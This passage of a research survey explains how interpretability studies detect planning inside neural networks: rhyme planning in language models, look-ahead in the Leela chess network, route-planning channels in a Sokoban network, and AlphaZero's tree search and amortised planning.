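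It is less clear how often Haiku does this. The 70% figure measures how well the model can write towards a word that researchers force on it, not how often it chooses such a word itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may have improvised, or planned in a form that their tools didn't detect. Haiku's weights aren't public, so other researchers have had to look for the same behaviour in open models.

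### Couplets in open models

Maar and colleagues used 10 rhyme sounds, with 105 first lines for each, and steered the models from one sound to another near the end of the first line. When they steered at the last word, nearly all of the 23 models rhymed with the new sound about as often as they normally rhymed with the original one. The words before the rhyme in the second line changed too. For "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards the sound of "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

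To find out whether the new words led up to the new rhyme, they used a simple test:

1. The model writes the second line, with or without steering.
2. The researchers delete the first line and the last word of the second.
3. The model fills in the missing word, with no steering and nothing to say that it should rhyme.

Maar and colleagues tested, for example, the line "And stood for years, enduring every", with its last word, "trick", removed. If a model completes this line with "trick" or another word with that sound more often than it does lines written to other rhymes, the line must have been leading to that sound. Every model exceeded this baseline. Lines written under steering led to the new sound about as strongly as ordinary lines led to the original one. They therefore conclude that models with at least one billion parameters plan.

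Hanna and Ameisen reached a less favourable conclusion with the Qwen-3 models. They used 985 first lines, which a Qwen-3 model with 32 billion parameters had written. The 14-billion-parameter model found a full rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% if only the vowel had to match. In the larger models, the attribution graphs mostly showed the following process:

1. The model writes the first part of the second line with little sign of a plan.
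2. Towards the end, features that mark the approaching end of a line of verse become active.
3. These make attention heads look back to the end of the first line, where other features mark the line's end.
4. The heads bring the sound of the first line's last word forward, and the model finds a word that fits.

Their interventions support this account. When they boosted the features for an approaching line end, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two words too early, and sometimes produced strings of rhymes such as "Beneath the gray lay stray". When they suppressed the same features, all but the smallest model rhymed less than 20% of the time on couplets they had previously rhymed. Suppressing the end-of-line features in the first line had a similar effect, presumably because the heads could no longer locate that position.

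They then replaced the rhyme itself. At the end of the first line, they reversed the features for the original sound and boosted those for another to seven times their usual strength. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which isn't bad given how often they rhyme normally. The intermediate words also changed more than they did when the model was simply sampling at random. But changed words aren't evidence of backward planning unless they suit the new ending, so Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word of each line and had the models fill it in again:

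| Words leading up to the rhyme | Steering while the last word is chosen | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Towards the new rhyme | New rhyme | About the same as in the next row |
| Written under steering | Towards the new rhyme | New rhyme | About the same as in the row above |
| Original | None | Original rhyme | Near 100% |
| Written under steering | None | Original rhyme | About 60% |

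The main result, in the first two rows, is that the words the model wrote under steering made the new rhyme no easier to reach than the original words did. The last two rows show that the new words made the old rhyme less likely, but this is weak evidence of planning. The researchers included only couplets that the model had rhymed successfully the first time, so the original words were almost bound to score near 100%. They conclude that these models plan forward in couplets but show little sign of planning backward.

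They did find a few features that might reflect planning over shorter distances. For lines that end "in the night", a feature promoting "night" could be active before the model wrote the phrase. Boosting this feature in a children's story turned a sentence about following a cat into one about seeing "a cat in the night". Boosting a feature for "dream" led to "a recurring dream". Such features appeared in only a small minority of couplets. Even in the largest model, at most 10% of steered stories included the word, prepared for it in this way and stayed coherent.

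### Where the rhyme takes effect

In Haiku, the "rabbit" features were active at the line break. Ma and Rui checked whether open models also keep rhyme information there, using 14 Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They first trained probes at the line break and at the next token to predict the last word of the second line. A large gap in probe performance between the two positions would mean that the information is concentrated at the line break, but they didn't find one in ordinary text.

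The gap grew with model size. In the Gemma-3 models, it rose from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. In the other two families, it was clear only in the largest models. From the probes alone, one would conclude that large models in general store a plan at the line break.

Patching gave a very different picture. Ma and Rui replaced the hidden states at one position, in all layers at once, with those from a line that ended on a different sound. This is how often the second line then took the new rhyme:

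| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

The other ten models also showed little or no effect at the line break. Llama-3.1-70B has information about the rhyme there, but replacing it makes almost no difference, because the model gets the rhyme from the last word of the first line.

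Gemma-3-27B was the only exception. When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time, the last word controlled the rhyme in the early layers and lost most of its effect around layer 30. At the same point the line break began to control the rhyme, and its effect peaked at 63% at layer 33. This makes sense if the network copies the sound from the last word to the line break at about that depth, because changing the last word after that would no longer affect what it copies.

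To find which attention heads do the copying, they ranked heads by how strongly each attended from the line break to the last word. Changing the top three together had almost no effect, but changing the top five was enough to change the rhyme. They first ran the normal prompt with only the last word's hidden state replaced and saved the five heads' outputs at the line break. They then inserted those outputs into an otherwise normal run. The new rhyme appeared 57% of the time, about 90% of the peak of 63%. Changing randomly chosen heads had no effect.

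These figures are rough because there were only five pairs of prompts. At the best layer, the success rate ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs. Ma and Rui repeated the comparison with steering vectors, which took far more data, and got the same pattern in the largest model they tested from each family. In Gemma-3-27B, steering at the line break produced the new rhyme 85% to 95% of the time.

Maar and colleagues also found that Qwen and Llama models respond strongly at the last word and hardly at the line break, while Gemma3 27B responds at both. They found that Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test, responds at both too. In that model, a feature for words that rhyme with "night" is active on such a word at the end of the first line and on the line break after it. It isn't active on the line break after the second line, where there is no rhyme left to prepare. A similar feature in Llama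 3.1 8B isn't active on line breaks.

Even in Gemma3 27B, the line break is only one of two positions that can supply the information needed to plan a rhyme. When Maar and colleagues stopped later positions from attending to the line break, the model still rhymed and planned well. It also did so when they blocked only the last word before the break, but it failed when they blocked both. This is compatible with Ma and Rui's result, since a line break that carries the wrong rhyme can mislead a model that would manage without it.

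### Why the studies disagree about planning

The three studies of open models report largely similar results from their interventions. They disagree mostly about what those results imply about planning.

One reason is the position at which the researchers intervene. Suppose a model never plans and only looks back for the rhyme when it reaches the end of the second line. If a researcher changes the hidden state at "fright", the last word of the first line, to resemble "fear", the model will look back, find the sound of "fear" and end on "appear". The intervention controls a word several tokens later only by changing what the model finds when it looks back, and editing the prompt could produce the same result. Successful steering at the last word of the first line is therefore weak evidence that the model has chosen anything in advance, and for most of the 23 models, steering had a strong effect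 only there.

An effect at the line break is more informative, because a line break has no sound of its own, so the network must have stored the rhyme there. But it may have stored only a copy of the sound. In Haiku, by contrast, the features stood for particular words, and the model could have chosen others. Maar and colleagues tried to steer at the line break between two words with the same sound, "light" and "night". This changed a word's probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B, less than when they steered between rhyme sounds. They suspect that planning for specific words emerges in larger models.

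The case for planning in the smaller models therefore depends on the words in between, and the two tests measure their effect differently. Maar and colleagues remove the first line and test whether the second line still favours the rhyme. Any preference above chance counts, however slight. Hanna and Ameisen keep the first line, continue pushing the model towards the new rhyme, and test whether the new words make that rhyme any more likely. A push that strong could easily hide a small contribution from the words. The two results could therefore both be right, since the intermediate words may slightly favour the rhyme but add little when the rhyme is already given.

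The test without the first line can also give a positive result for reasons that have little to do with planning. A first line about the night tends to lead to a second line about darkness and stars, which may well end on "light" or "bright" even if the model doesn't use rhyme. Steering partly solves this problem, because the first line then has a different rhyme from the one being steered towards. But a vector averaged over lines that end on words like "pain" and "rain" could carry some of their meaning as well as their sound.

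The test also doesn't show how far ahead a model plans. It removes only the last word, so a model that looks back at the first line just two or three words before the end, and then writes "in the night", will pass. The attention heads that Maar and colleagues studied in Gemma2 9B look back at the first line throughout the second, but usually affect the output only towards the end of the second line. This fits the late look-back that Hanna and Ameisen describe. Looking back this late would count as backward planning under either definition if the model chose "in the" because of "night", but it would shape only the last few words of the line.

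Ma and Rui can't settle this question because they measured only the rhyme. The prompts they list also supply the first three words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", so the model couldn't change how the line began.

### The effect of scale

Larger models do better on most of these tests. In the Qwen-3 models, forward planning improves at smaller sizes than backward planning does. The couplet results for the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models show slight signs of backward planning, although the overall result is negative. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that a network learns to plan only after it has used up simpler ways of reducing its loss. Choosing between "a" and "an" comes up constantly in training and requires looking one word ahead. Preparing a rhyme is rarer and harder, and each rhyme needs different preparation.

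Size doesn't fully explain which models use the line break, since Gemma2 9B does and Llama-3.1-70B, with almost eight times as many parameters, doesn't. Nobody has yet identified what in the Gemma models' design or training causes the difference. It's also uncertain whether using the line break makes a model better at planning, because a model can also get the rhyme from the line's last word whenever it needs it.

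Training after the next-token stage may also affect planning. In Maar and colleagues' experiments, instruction-tuned models rhymed better than base models and generally scored higher on planning. The Qwen-3 results are less consistent, with tuned models much better at choosing "is" but slightly worse at choosing "an". Hanna and Ameisen expect reinforcement learning to encourage planning more than teacher forcing does, because it makes the model continue from its own mistakes, but they haven't tested this.

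The gap between Haiku and the open models could come from size, training or the tools used to study them. Lindsey and colleagues used a transcoder that could pick out "rabbit" as a separate feature, whereas most experiments on open models changed whole hidden states or rhyme sounds. Applying the same word-level test to a large open model would help separate these explanations.

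## Look-ahead inside networks that play chess and Sokoban

In a chess puzzle, the player has only one winning move at each turn, and a chess program can work out the whole sequence beforehand. Researchers therefore know which future moves a network should represent if it looks ahead, and can check its hidden states for them. They can also shift a single piece so that the sequence no longer works and see how the network's choice changes. In the couplet experiments, researchers couldn't know in advance which word a model should plan, because "rabbit" and "habit" both make an acceptable second line.

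### A chess network without its search program

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a search program. They switched off the search and kept the policy network, which gives a probability for every legal move in one forward pass. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, about the size of the smallest GPT-2.

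The network treats each of the 64 squares as a token, and each square can use information from every other. To score a move, it uses only the final hidden states of the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store future moves on the squares those moves involve, so they looked there.

A network can solve many puzzles without looking ahead. A knight that attacks the king and queen at once is usually well placed, for example, and a network can learn to recognise the shape. To find positions where this kind of pattern isn't enough, the researchers started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess and kept those that met three conditions:

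1. A much smaller network, with 390,000 parameters, gave none of the player's winning moves a probability above 10%.
2. Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%.
3. The small network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the sequence was predictable.

About 22,500 puzzles remained.

### One puzzle, layer by layer

In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6 (move 1), Black has to capture it with a pawn (move 2), and White's rook goes from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate (move 3). Giving up the knight looks like a mistake unless the network takes move 3 into account.

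Jenner and colleagues tested this with activation patching. For each puzzle, a program generated a few hundred altered positions by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or relocating one other piece. It kept those where Leela's probability for the right move fell below 10% while the small network's preference for it hardly dropped. Among these, it chose the position that changed the small network's output least. The alteration therefore affected Leela's output strongly, but simple pattern recognition mostly missed it. The researchers then copied hidden states from the altered position into a run on the original puzzle, one square and one layer at a time.

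In the knight puzzle, the two inputs differed only on h6, which is on the same file as h4. As expected, patching h6 had the largest effect in the early layers. In the middle layers, patching h4 had the largest effect, although no piece lands there until White's next turn. In the late layers, patching g6 had the largest effect. The knight lands on that square, and the network gets part of the move's score there.

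The same pattern held on average over all the puzzles. The researchers measured effects in log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct first move. At layer 10, patching the landing square of move 3 lowered the log odds by 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. As a demanding comparison, they also patched the most influential of the 61 squares left in each puzzle after excluding the altered square and the landing squares of moves 1 and 3. This lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 37%.

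To find what carries the information from h4 to g6, the researchers patched the attention heads one at a time. A head in layer 12, which they call L12H12, had by far the largest average effect. Its attention weights form a table of 4,096 entries, one for each pair of squares. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest entry was the one that carries information from the landing square of move 3 to that of move 1. Setting this entry to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 to zero together had a much smaller effect. In most puzzles, though, the drop from removing the entry was less than 1.5, so other components probably carry this information too.

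Other heads seem to work out what a future move would lead to. Jenner and colleagues found 22 heads that attend along knight moves, 27 along bishop moves and 29 along rook moves, out of 360. If move 3 puts a rook on h4, the rook heads could help determine what the rook would attack from there. To test this, the researchers used puzzles whose winning line continues past move 3, and stopped the heads for the type of piece moved on move 3 from drawing on the square where it lands. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Doing the same to the heads for other pieces made little difference.

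They also trained a probe to find the landing square of move 3. For each candidate square y, it computes

score(y) = h(y)ᵀ Uᵀ V h(t₁) + c

where h(y) is the hidden state at that square, h(t₁) is the hidden state at the landing square of move 1, and training sets the matrices U and V and the number c. The probe chose the right square 92% of the time after layer 12. On a copy of Leela with random weights it managed only 15%, so the probe wasn't doing most of the work itself.

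The 92% applies only to puzzles that Leela had solved and in which the reply was easy to predict. The patching and attention results show that Leela also uses information about the later move, which is good evidence of look-ahead in these positions.

These results don't show how often Leela looks ahead in an ordinary game, where many positions don't require it. The selection also favoured sacrifices. Moves 1 and 2 had the same landing square in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before selection, usually because the opponent captured a piece there. The effects were weaker in the remaining 17%, where the single entry in L12H12 mattered less than the other 4,095 combined.

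The evidence that Leela connects two of its own moves is stronger than the evidence that it follows the sequence through the opponent's reply between them. Patching the reply's landing square had little effect, even where that square differed from the landing square of move 1. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies may have been too obvious to matter. They tested only the winning line, so they couldn't tell whether Leela compares it with other lines.

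### Longer lines and alternative moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, repeated the experiments for moves 5 and 7, the player's third and fourth moves. Patching the landing square of move 5 lowered the probability of the right first move in most types of puzzle, but by very different amounts. The effect was large when the opponent's move 4 landed on the same square as the player's move 3, capturing the piece that had just moved. It almost disappeared when move 5 went to the square where the opponent had just moved.

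The landing square of move 3 followed a similar pattern. L12H12 also carried information directly from the landing square of move 5 to that of move 1 in some puzzles. This suggests that the network uses some of the same components at different depths. Move 7 seems to be close to the limit of the network's look-ahead. Patching its landing square had only a small effect, and a probe for it did only slightly better than the same probe on a network with random weights.

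Cruz then looked for signs that Leela represents more than one line of play. He selected 609 puzzles where Leela gave two different first moves a probability of at least 30% each and where the likely continuations used different squares. For example, if White could play either a knight move followed by a rook move or a queen move followed by a bishop move, patching the square where the bishop would land often made the knight move more likely, while patching the square where the rook would land often made it less likely.

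This goes further than finding both "rabbit" and "habit" at a line break, because the continuation of each line of play affects which first move the network prefers. But the move probabilities have to add up to one, so lowering the queen move's score automatically raises the knight move's probability. The network could score each line separately and compare them only in the final step, which turns scores into probabilities. L12H12 seemed to work this way, carrying information within each line but not between lines. The result is also tentative because the groups Cruz analysed contained only 36 to 111 puzzles. He says he can't definitively distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

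### Solutions that later layers override

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, used the logit lens to see which move Leela favours partway through a forward pass. This method converts the hidden states after a given layer directly into move probabilities, as if the remaining layers added nothing.

In one mate-in-two puzzle, the hidden states before the first layer favoured a queen move. The early layers favoured captures, layer 9 a check and layer 12 a quiet rook move. All these moves would have lost. The winning knight sacrifice ranked first only in the final output. Across many positions, the middle layers' ranking of moves was almost uncorrelated with the final ranking, so the network doesn't just become steadily more confident in an early choice.

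In other puzzles, the right move ranks first in an intermediate layer, but a later layer replaces it. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using selection criteria similar to those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that Leela solved. Some of the forgotten puzzles were checkmates in two, where looking ahead to the player's next move should be enough to find the solution.

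A middle layer could find the right move by luck, especially if it favours checks and captures, which are often the solution to a puzzle, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The landing square of move 3 was again unusually important, and probes identified that move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In one puzzle, Leela's final probability for the right move was only 5.8%, and removing the single attention entry in L12H12 reduced it to 1.0%. Look-ahead was therefore still raising the probability of the right move, but not enough to make it Leela's top choice.

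The right move is usually replaced late. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, it still ranked first after the last attention layer, so only the final MLP could have displaced it. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of cases, and in 68.3% the network chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues conclude that a preference for safe play, which is sensible in most positions, overrides the result of look-ahead. They also ran the search that would have produced the training data for these positions. It gave the right move 93.1% of the weight on average, so the training target was not the cause.

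They tested their explanation by steering the network at layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129. However, the steered network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in that set that no layer had solved before, so the change did more than restore earlier solutions. Part of the improvement may therefore come from making the network play more aggressively, which helps in puzzles because the answer is often a sacrifice.

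### A Sokoban network trained by trial and error

Leela's training data came from a search program, so its training rewarded it for reaching the same conclusions as a search. Researchers have also found planning in a network that had no search program to imitate. This network plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner is stuck there. A standard level has four boxes and four targets on an eight-by-eight grid, and a careless push can make it unsolvable long before this becomes obvious.

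Guez and colleagues introduced the network in 2019 as the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. It is recurrent, so unlike Leela it keeps its hidden states from one move to the next. Each of its three layers has 32 channels of hidden states, and each channel is a grid that matches the board. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move. It learned by reinforcement learning, with a small penalty for every step and rewards for placing boxes and finishing the level. It was not given a model of the game's rules or a search procedure.

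According to *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), Guez and colleagues argued that the network plans, on the evidence that it learned from relatively little data, coped with different numbers of boxes and played better with more time to compute. But behaviour alone can't rule out that the network follows a good set of rules of thumb instead of planning.

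In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in the hidden states of a DRC network they had trained. They used linear probes to predict, for each square, either the direction from which the player will next step onto it or the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. The possible predictions are up, down, left, right and never. Each probe reads only the 32 numbers that one layer holds for that square.

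These probes did far better than probes trained on the board itself, so the network had computed much of the answer. When the researchers drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets, with an occasional gap. Some routes changed over successive moves. In one level, the network first planned an obvious but blocked route, then replaced it with a longer one that worked.

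### Changing the plan

To test whether the network uses these arrows, Bush and colleagues wrote new ones into its hidden states by steering. At a chosen square, they added the direction that a probe associates with an answer such as "left". They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. Without interference, the network took the short route. The researchers added "never" along the short route and an arrow pointing into the long one. They counted a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size:

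| Layer changed | Player's route, probe vectors | Player's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The network clearly uses these representations to decide where to go. The result is weakest for boxes at layer 1, particularly because the success rates for random vectors varied widely between runs. The researchers also added "never" again at every step, so the experiment doesn't show that the network would stick to an altered plan on its own. In their examples, though, the arrows on unedited squares also changed to fit the new route, so the edit seems to have made the network form a different plan.

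### What extra thinking time buys

Bush and colleagues also made the network stand still for the first five steps of a level, which gave it 15 extra passes through its layers. During this time, the arrows predicted its later moves more and more accurately. Bush and colleagues take this as a sign that the plan improves, but it shows only that the plan gets closer to what the network will eventually do, which may not be a good solution.

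The number of levels solved is better evidence. Bush and colleagues tested versions of the network saved during its first 50 million training steps. The better the probes could read the plan in a version, the more additional levels it tended to solve when given extra time before acting. This suggests that the network uses the extra time to work on its plan.

Taufeeque and colleagues report that showing the network the first board ten times before it moves improves its solve rate by a modest 4.7%. They also describe earlier work by Taufeeque, Quirke and others (2024), which found that the network often pauses for a few steps unprompted and that its plan changes faster during these pauses.

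### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque and colleagues read the plan of another DRC network without probes. They identified 59 of its 96 channels as path channels. A high value at a square in a "box right" channel, for example, means that the player will push a box on that square to the right. Erasing what the path channels had carried over from the previous step lowered the solve rate by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and erasing a random 37 of the path channels lowered it by 41.3%.

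Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover steps 10 to 50. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, the long-term channel stores the second push until the first is over, and then the short-term channel stores it.

The network builds these paths with kernels, small grids of weights that update each square from the squares around it. Suppose a box is in column 1 of a row and its target is in column 7, with nothing in between. The player has to push the box right from each of columns 1 to 6. In simplified form, the "box right" channel fills up like this:

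| Stage | Columns marked "push right" |
|---|---|
| The network detects the box and the target | 1, 6 |
| After one extension | 1, 2, 5, 6 |
| After two extensions | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |

One set of kernels extends the path forward from the box, and another extends it backward from the target. Working from the box alone would take five extensions. Bush and colleagues had already suspected from their arrows that the network searched from both ends, and Taufeeque and colleagues identified the weights responsible. Other kernels let a path turn, but their weights are smaller, so the network tends to extend a path straight until something blocks it.

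Walls put negative values into the path channels, and the same kernels spread these values back along the path. In one 20-by-20 level, a path that started at the target ran upwards, turned and hit a wall. The negative values travelled back and weakened the path until an alternative replaced it at an earlier junction. When the researchers made the values at the wall positive, the network drew its path straight through the wall. In a test on cases from 512 levels, similar changes stopped the neighbouring part of the path from fading in 85.1% of cases for the long-term channels and 48.9% for the short-term ones.

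If two paths lead from the same box, the short-term channels for different directions suppress one another, and only the one with the higher value stays active. When the researchers removed the connections between two of these channels, both paths stayed active. They also found path channels, extension kernels and this mutual suppression in four more DRC networks trained from different random starting points.

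### How close this comes to search

Taufeeque and colleagues say a search algorithm needs a way to represent states, a model of what each action does, a rule for what to explore next and a way to evaluate the results. The Sokoban network has at least part of each. Its path channels represent moves on particular squares, and its kernels encode where a push moves a box. It explores by extending paths from both ends, and a path's strength helps determine whether the network keeps it. The network also drops failed paths and chooses between competing ones. The chess experiments didn't clearly show a network doing either.

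The DRC network represents parts of several routes on the same set of grids, whereas a conventional search program would keep a separate record of the board after each sequence of moves it considers, including the new positions of the other boxes. Once one route becomes dominant, the network suppresses the others, so it has no list of scored alternatives to return to.

The network also chooses between routes crudely, without measuring their lengths. Taufeeque and colleagues started it with two partly drawn routes to a target, one 13 squares long and the other 7. It chose the longer route when both had two squares left to fill in, but the shorter one when the longer had three left and the shorter still had two. The network seems to favour the route that connects first with a strong signal. Short routes usually connect sooner, so this normally gives sensible results.

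On very large boards, the signal for a path also fades after 10 to 15 squares, probably because the network trained only on small boards. Multiplying the weights that maintain and update the hidden states by 1.2 let it solve one type of level on a 40-by-40 board, but larger factors could trap it in loops. Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving an obstacle slightly sometimes changes its plan.

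The network's design probably helped it learn this procedure. Its kernels, like Sokoban moves, affect neighbouring squares, and its recurrent hidden states let a path grow over many passes. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban network with a different design, a ResNet, and in a DRC network that plays a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether a generic network would learn to plan in a generic environment.

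Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the DRC network is a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues a goal of its own through internal reasoning. Their argument depends on treating the strength of a path as the value the network assigns to it. That value differs from the training reward, which penalises every step, but the difference does little harm in ordinary levels.

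## How explicit search works and what a single pass lacks

The chess experiments used Leela's network without its search. In tournaments, Leela uses search too, running the network on many possible future positions before each move. Leela's developers adopted this method, Monte Carlo tree search, from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself.

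### Monte Carlo tree search in AlphaZero

AlphaZero's network takes a position s and gives two outputs:

(p, v) = f(s)

Here p contains a probability for each move, and v estimates the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a search that uses both outputs to build a tree in which each node is a position and each branch is a move. For each branch, the program stores the network's probability for the move (its prior, P), the number of times it has followed the branch (N) and the average value it found there (Q).

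The tree grows by one position at a time, in rounds called simulations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides a simulation into four phases:

1. **Selection:** starting from the current position, the program follows one branch after another until it reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet.
2. **Expansion:** it adds this position to the tree, with a branch for each legal move.
3. **Evaluation:** the network estimates the value of the new position.
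4. **Backup:** the program includes this value in the average of every branch it followed and adds one to their counts. It flips the sign at each level, because a good position for one player is bad for the other.

Older versions of Monte Carlo tree search evaluated a position by playing random moves from it until the game ended, hence the name. AlphaZero uses its network's estimate instead.

In the selection phase, the program follows the branch with the highest score, which *MiniZero* (2023) gives as

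score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √( Σ_b N(s, b) ) / ( 1 + N(s, a) )

The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second favours moves that have a high probability under the network and that the program has rarely tried. The second term shrinks each time the program follows the move and grows when the program follows other moves. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. After the simulations, AlphaZero plays the move it has followed most often.

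### A worked example

Suppose a player has two legal moves. Move A captures a pawn, and the network gives it a prior of 0.7. Move B is quiet and has a prior of 0.3. B is better, because the opponent has a strong reply to A. Let c be 1.25, which *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (2021) uses when the counts are low, and let Q be 0 for a move that the program hasn't tried. The values in the fifth column are invented:

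| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Move followed | Value found | Average for that move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | A | +0.1 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.38 | A | −0.5 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.53 | B | +0.4 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.72 | B | +0.6 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.75 | B | +0.5 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.45 | 0.71 | B | +0.5 | 0.50 |

In simulation 1 both scores are zero, and the program breaks the tie in favour of the higher prior. In simulation 2 the scores are

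A: 0.1 + 1.25 × 0.7 × √1 / 2 = 0.54

B: 0 + 1.25 × 0.3 × √1 / 1 = 0.38

so the program follows A again. This time it goes one move further, to the position after the opponent's strong reply, which the network rates at −0.5. That lowers A's average to −0.2, and the program turns to B. After six simulations it has followed B four times and A twice, so it plays B. The network's weights haven't changed. The program got a better answer from the same network by running it on later positions.

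If B's average stays at 0.5, the program tries A again in the tenth simulation, because A's score has risen to 0.675 and B's is 0.641. With c at 2.5, the initial value in *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020), it would return to A in the sixth simulation.

Traditional chess engines such as Stockfish use alpha-beta search, which assumes that each player picks the best available reply. Alpha-beta search would rate A at −0.5 as soon as it reached the strong reply, whereas AlphaZero's average is still −0.2, so averaging adjusts more slowly to a single refutation. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging suits a neural network better, because the network's errors tend to cancel out, while alpha-beta search passes the largest errors up to the root.

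### Training a network to replace the search

AlphaZero also uses the results of its searches as training data. In the example, the program followed A in a third of the simulations and B in two thirds. If π stands for these shares and z for the final result of the game, training minimises

loss = (z − v)² − Σ_a π(a) log p(a) + a penalty on large weights

The middle term pushes the network's probabilities from 0.7 and 0.3 towards 0.33 and 0.67. The next time a similar position comes up, the network's first guess will already reflect part of what the search found. This is amortised planning, in which the program does the search during training and reuses the results in later decisions.

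Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network can play chess without search. They took about 530 million positions from 10 million Lichess games. Stockfish 16 then evaluated each legal move in each position for 50 milliseconds to estimate the player's chance of winning after it. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish 8,864 days.

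The largest network is a transformer with 270 million parameters and 16 layers. It takes a position and one legal move as input and predicts which of 128 ranges contains Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move, usually about 30 times, and plays the one with the highest expected chance of winning. So the program compares alternatives, but only one move deep.

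They also trained smaller networks to predict Stockfish's best move in a single pass, which fits the definition of amortised planning more closely. A nine-million-parameter network of this kind solved 65.7% of a set of puzzles, compared with 83.3% for one that rated every move. Much of this gap seems to come from the amount of training data, because rating every move gives about 29 times as many examples.

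Chess players and programs have Elo ratings, which convert to expected scores. If d is the difference between two ratings, the stronger player's expected score per game is

1 / ( 1 + 10^(−d/400) )

where a draw counts as half a point. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 means 91%. The 270-million-parameter network reached 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs there. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games while programs play on, that the two groups' ratings are hard to compare, and that programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. In a tournament among programs, the network again scored 2299, and the version of Stockfish that had labelled its data scored 2711.

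Memorisation can't explain these results. The network found the whole solution to 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, and only 1.33% of the starting positions were in its training data.

The network's weaknesses have more to do with planning. It sees the current position without the earlier moves, so it can't tell when it is about to repeat a position for the third time and draw the game, and the researchers had to add a check for this. In overwhelmingly winning positions, it estimates a near-100% chance of winning for many moves. It may start on a checkmate in five, switch to a different one on the next move, and never finish. The researchers therefore let Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all of them scored above 99%, so the network's published ratings include a little help from search.

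### The same network with and without search

In 2017 DeepMind published ratings for AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero. It reached 5,185 with search, and its network alone reached 3,055. The gap in chess is smaller but still large. Ruoss and colleagues included AlphaZero and a version of Leela in their tournament:

| Network | Policy output only | Value output only | 400 simulations per move |
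|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Newer comparisons give similar results. In *CHSM8* (2026), search raised the chess model ChessLFM's rating from 1687 to 2001 and its time per move from 24 to 759 milliseconds. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) compares three late versions of one network. Going from 64 to 400 searches per move added between 310 and 380 points, although the two settings faced Stockfish at different strengths. Training from the first version to the last added only 16 points at 64 searches and no sustained gain at 400. Search also helped in the card game Legends of Code and Magic, where a network in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) beat a champion program in 26.8% of games without search and 51.35% with it.

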